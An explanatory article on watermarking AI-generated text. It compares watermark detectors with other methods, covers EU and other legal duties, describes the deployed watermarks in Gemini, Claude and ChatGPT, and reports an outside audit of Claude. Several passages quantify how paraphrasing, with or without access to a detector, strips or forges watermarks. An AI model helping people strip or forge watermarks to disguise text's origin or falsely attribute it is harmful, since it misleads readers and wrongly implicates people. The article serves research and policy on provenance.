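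Newer watermarks may avoid this trade-off. In the *TextSeal* evaluation, three annotators judged each of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. They favoured the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unwatermarked one in 620, and had no clear preference in the rest. The students in the 2023 study couldn't call a tie, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but a preference as large as theirs would probably have been visible in the *TextSeal* results.

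### How watermarking compared with other detectors

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call watermarking "the most reliable approach in our study". They compared it with three alternatives:

- Retrieval, which Krishna and colleagues proposed alongside Dipper, requires the company to store everything its model writes. The detector searches the store for something that resembles the text in question.
- DetectGPT needs no preparation by the company. It makes many small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model finds the original more probable than the altered versions, as tends to happen with machine-written text.
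- RADAR is a classifier, a model trained to sort human from machine text. Its developers trained it against a paraphraser that was learning to fool it.

The texts started at 1,000 tokens, and the team focused on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. After machine paraphrasing, retrieval performed as well as the watermark or better, and RADAR performed reasonably well, especially against GPT-3.5. The watermark outperformed both on the copy-paste test, where WinMax had the largest lead when only 10% of the document was watermarked. DetectGPT performed worst in every test, and on longer paraphrases it rated human writing as more machine-like than the paraphrased machine text.

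The watermark therefore ranked first largely because of the copy-paste test, in which its detector was built to look for fragments while retrieval compared whole documents with the stored texts. A retrieval system that searched passage by passage might well have closed much of the gap. Other parts of the set-up favoured retrieval. Its store held only the test outputs, whereas a commercial service would have to search billions of texts and would find more accidental matches. The team also surrounded the pasted pieces with another machine-written answer to the same prompt, which made the document resemble the stored original more than human text would have. They acknowledge that this was generous to retrieval.

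The other two comparisons are weaker evidence. RADAR could process only 512 tokens, so its results could not improve with text beyond that length, and its developers had tuned it to detect Vicuna, not LLaMA. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they are unsure why DetectGPT performed so badly, and suggest that it may need careful tuning for each combination of models. They also did not test any of the three on the students' rewrites, so the study doesn't show which detector works best against human paraphrasing.

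The claim that watermarking gains more from additional text than its rivals is better supported. When only a small share of a document was watermarked, retrieval and RADAR scored it as less like machine output as it grew longer, while detection with WinMax kept improving. DetectGPT's results also got worse with length under paraphrasing.

A company can use more than one method. Liang and colleagues trained a general classifier on marked and unmarked text and used it alongside each watermark's own detector. After Dipper rewrote OPT's texts at the 40% setting, fewer than 7% escaped both. But two detectors produce more false alarms than one, up to 2% if each allows 1%. The unmarked examples in this experiment also came from ChatGPT, not from people or from OPT without a watermark, so the classifier may have learned to tell ChatGPT from OPT and might do much worse on human writing.

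## Text watermarks in law and in deployed AI products

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ended their paper by discussing where watermarks would help. Unmarked machine-written text mostly goes unnoticed, but a watermark forces anyone who wants to hide the text's origin to make an effort. They thought this was enough to track AI text as it spreads online when nobody is trying to disguise it, though they accepted that a motivated attacker could defeat the watermark. They also thought the right use depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a classroom, a false accusation is serious, and even a correct detection does very little for the student's learning. A social network filtering spam can tolerate more errors, especially if it uses the watermark as one signal among several and explains the watermark's limits in its terms of service.

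The claim about effort holds only if the models people use carry a watermark, and in 2023 hardly any did. That July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other provenance measures (records of where content came from and how it was made), but only for audio and images. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered text, and told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling synthetic content. Neither the promise nor the order required companies to mark text, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

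OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company said it had prioritized audiovisual content. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists OpenAI's objections to marking text. People could easily remove the watermark, even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms at OpenAI's scale, and watermarking would disproportionately burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write.

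### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to make sure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking method must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This qualification matters for text because no deployed watermark reliably survives a thorough rewrite of something as short as an email. Since nobody knows how to build one that does, the Act presumably doesn't require it.

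The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, extended the deadline to 2 December for systems already on the market. Text generated before August does not have to be marked retroactively. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the amendment affected none of the Act's other transparency duties. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, says that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can also fall under the duty, and that breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

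Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and those that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. In a study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) observed that the Act does not define assistive use, and suggested that correcting the grammar of a human-written text might qualify. The Commission's guidelines give examples of standard editing. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the guidelines also exclude source code, very short strings of characters, and output that only other machines will process.

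About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code of practice by the time the duty began. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final code normally calls for at least two layers of marking, because no single technique meets all four requirements. For free-form text, the code accepts one layer, since plain text can't carry metadata. A copied paragraph therefore has no backup like the signed record that may stay attached to an image file after the image loses its watermark.

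How well a text watermark must withstand paraphrasing remains unsettled. *Watermarking: from Impossibility to Auditable Compliance* (2026) argues that a compliance assessment must include how the watermark performs after relevant edits. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that the code has no agreed test. Existing benchmarks use different text lengths, edits and false positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another.

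California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool, but it does not cover text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to text as well and rely mainly on file metadata and visible labels, which someone copying a passage can leave out. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

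### The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Google has marked text from its Gemini apps since 2024 with SynthID-Text. The green-list method makes favoured tokens more likely, whereas SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and chooses among them in a knockout tournament. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a pseudorandom score, and the higher score wins each match. More rounds make the watermark stronger, and the detector recomputes the scores and averages them. In the configuration that providers report using, the model's probabilities stay the same when averaged over all possible keys. Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live responses, with and without the watermark, and found no difference, though it published only aggregate results.

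Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after August 2 would watermark its text with a version of SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn it off. The company said the watermark has no practical effect on quality, contains no identifying information, and survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Many users were unconvinced, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removes the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues noted that critics were calling the watermark both trivially removable and inescapable.

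No outsider could switch off Claude's watermark for comparison, so Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's public SynthID-Text code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the random seed did. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 39% of 200-token passages on both models, and 59% and 56% of 400-token passages. These rates are low for unedited text. Google also distributes a trained detector, which might do better than the simple average used in this test.

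Users had complained most loudly that a watermark would spoil Claude's code. In the same tests, watermarking lowered the share of working programs by three percentage points on Llama and not at all on Gemma. Detection barely beat chance, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.57, and more than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a problem for providers, who they think must make code detectable as well as other output. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, which largely removes that problem.

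OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with its own watermark, textGrain. Xiang Li, first author of the technical report, explained how it works to Fan Xiaoli (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but someone who holds the actual key knows which word it favored. In some earlier watermarks the key fully determined the choice, so the same prompt tended to produce the same answer. textGrain's entropy budget prevents this, which keeps answers varied but also limits the watermark's signal.

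In OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The watermark is to become the default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, while business customers anywhere can switch it on for some models. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and Fan reported the company's test results, which use a target false positive rate of 1%:

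| Text | Length | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, unedited | 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, unedited | 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, before any change | 400 tokens | 92% |
| Editing test, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 400 tokens | 66% |
| Editing test, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 400 tokens | 17% |

Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. OpenAI also found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but released no figures for that comparison.

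The effects of length, predictability and editing all match the pattern that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in 2023. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions of equal width, the detection rates imply that about 73% of the average signal survives when 10% of the words change, and about 37% when 25% do. Under the square-root rule for text length, restoring the detection rate to 92% would take roughly 740 tokens with 10% of the words changed and 3,000 with 25% changed. Real texts would probably need more. Under the same rule, a detector that catches 80% of passages at 200 tokens should catch 98% at 400, but OpenAI measured 95%.

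These numbers can't be compared directly with the 800 tokens reported in the 2023 paper. That figure is for strongly watermarked answers that people had rewritten, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, while OpenAI's figures use 1 in 100. Under the same normal approximation, textGrain's detector would catch only about 38% of unedited 400-token psychology passages at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

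Better detectors might recover some of the loss without changing how the model writes. OpenAI's technical report proposes adding up one score per token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that when a fixed share of a text stays marked, this method's rate of missed watermarks falls more slowly than it could as the text gets longer. They designed a test that uses the same token scores and makes that rate fall as fast as possible. Their result applies in the limit of very long texts, so the gain on a 400-token passage may be small.

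### Who may use the detector

OpenAI gives access to its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. The detector shows whether a text carries an OpenAI watermark, but nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI keeps it off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic promised a public detection service in August. On 2 December, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...* (Byrne, 2026) reported that Scott Aaronson, the former OpenAI researcher who devised the Gumbel-max watermark, was glad that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

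Watermark researchers have usually argued for keeping detectors secret because an attacker with one could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector would help, using answers averaging 360 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Paraphrasing without a detector hid the watermark in 70% of Gumbel-max texts and 90% of green-list texts. With a detector that returns only yes or no, the attacker could stop at the first paraphrase the detector didn't flag, which raised the rates to 81% and 96%. A detector that showed the score of every token made removal almost certain.

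A yes-or-no detector therefore does the provider fairly little harm, mainly because paraphrasing works so well without one. The 90% figure is also a much worse result for the green-list method than the AUCs in the 2023 paper, even though the green share and bias were the same. The strict threshold and the short texts probably explain part of the difference.

Access to detailed scores would also make it easier to forge a watermark on text the model never wrote, and so to blame a company or a person falsely. Milis and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, suggest splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one. Manipulating the public half unbalances the two scores, and the company can test for that.

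This proposal addresses attackers but not OpenAI's worry about errors, since a teacher could still trust a public verdict too much. But secrecy doesn't help a falsely accused student either. As Nemecek and colleagues point out, people can dispute a result only through the company whose detector produced it. Publishing error rates by text length and refusing to judge short passages would help with both problems.

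### What a positive or negative result means

If a detector finds no OpenAI watermark in an essay, that is very weak evidence that a person wrote it. *Watermarking* lists four possibilities: a person wrote the essay, another company's model wrote it, OpenAI's model wrote it without the watermark, or someone removed the watermark. The third case covers a lot of text, since OpenAI leaves the watermark off by default in most of the world. The detector may also have missed the watermark, as it does in about one in five unedited 200-token psychology passages.

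Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, also weaken the 2023 argument about effort. Someone who runs one controls how it picks each token and can leave the watermark out. For many people, hiding the origin of a text may take no more effort than choosing a different model. Laws that cover every large provider leave fewer models without a watermark, but they are hard to enforce when a model runs on a private computer. The watermark is most useful for text from people who had no reason to avoid it, which is the setting Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind.

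Anthropic acknowledges that a positive result shows the model's involvement, not authorship, because an essay that a student wrote and Claude polished can also carry the watermark. European law exempts standard editing from the duty to mark, but Claude's watermark applies to all the text that new models generate. If the model changes only a few commas, the mark should be faint, because most of the output copies the student's words and the watermark key has few word choices to influence. Heavier editing would leave a stronger mark. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured how often such text triggers the detector, and Li told Fan that textGrain can't show what share of a passage a person wrote.

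Ordinary false alarms also occur. At a 1% false positive rate, a school that checks 1,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about ten on average. The 2023 warning about classrooms applies fully to these products.

### Checking a provider's claims

Providers may also describe their watermarks inaccurately, and outsiders have few ways to check. They can inspect Claude's output for hidden characters, and what they have found has been consistent with Anthropic's account. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an audit of Claude, found that detecting the watermark itself without the key is much harder.

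He began with a published test in which a model copies a phrase ending in a run of digits and then chooses one of four words, such as the names of fruits. Because the words that the watermark makes more likely depend on the preceding tokens, a watermarked model should favour different fruits after different digits. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked.

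The watermark may still have been there. SynthID-Text skips any position whose preceding tokens have already occurred, to avoid repeating the same preference. If Claude's version counts the prompt as earlier text, copying the digits turns the watermark off at the positions being tested. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on a small open model he had watermarked himself, but he couldn't tell whether Claude works the same way.

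Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a 40-digit number that did not appear in that form in the prompt. The probability that Fable chose its preferred word now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some digits than for others, which made the audit inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An unmarked Qwen model also varied by 59 points in the same kind of test, so a shift this large can occur without a watermark.

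The most persuasive evidence came from a later test. By 8 November, Anthropic also listed the other two Claude models as marked. When Desyatirikov retested them, one had developed a shift as large as Fable's, with the same pattern and no refusals. He could compare this with the model's earlier result, which he could not do for Fable, and a watermark is the most natural explanation for the change.

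Even a clear result would have left the privacy question open. A company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key fits, without visibly changing the text. Anthropic denies that its watermark can identify anyone, but no test of the output could show whether customers share a key or have their own. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched samples with and without the watermark, along with detector scores and settings, so that outsiders can check most of the other claims. They argue that only an independent auditor with access to the company's systems could check the keys, and no such accredited body exists yet.
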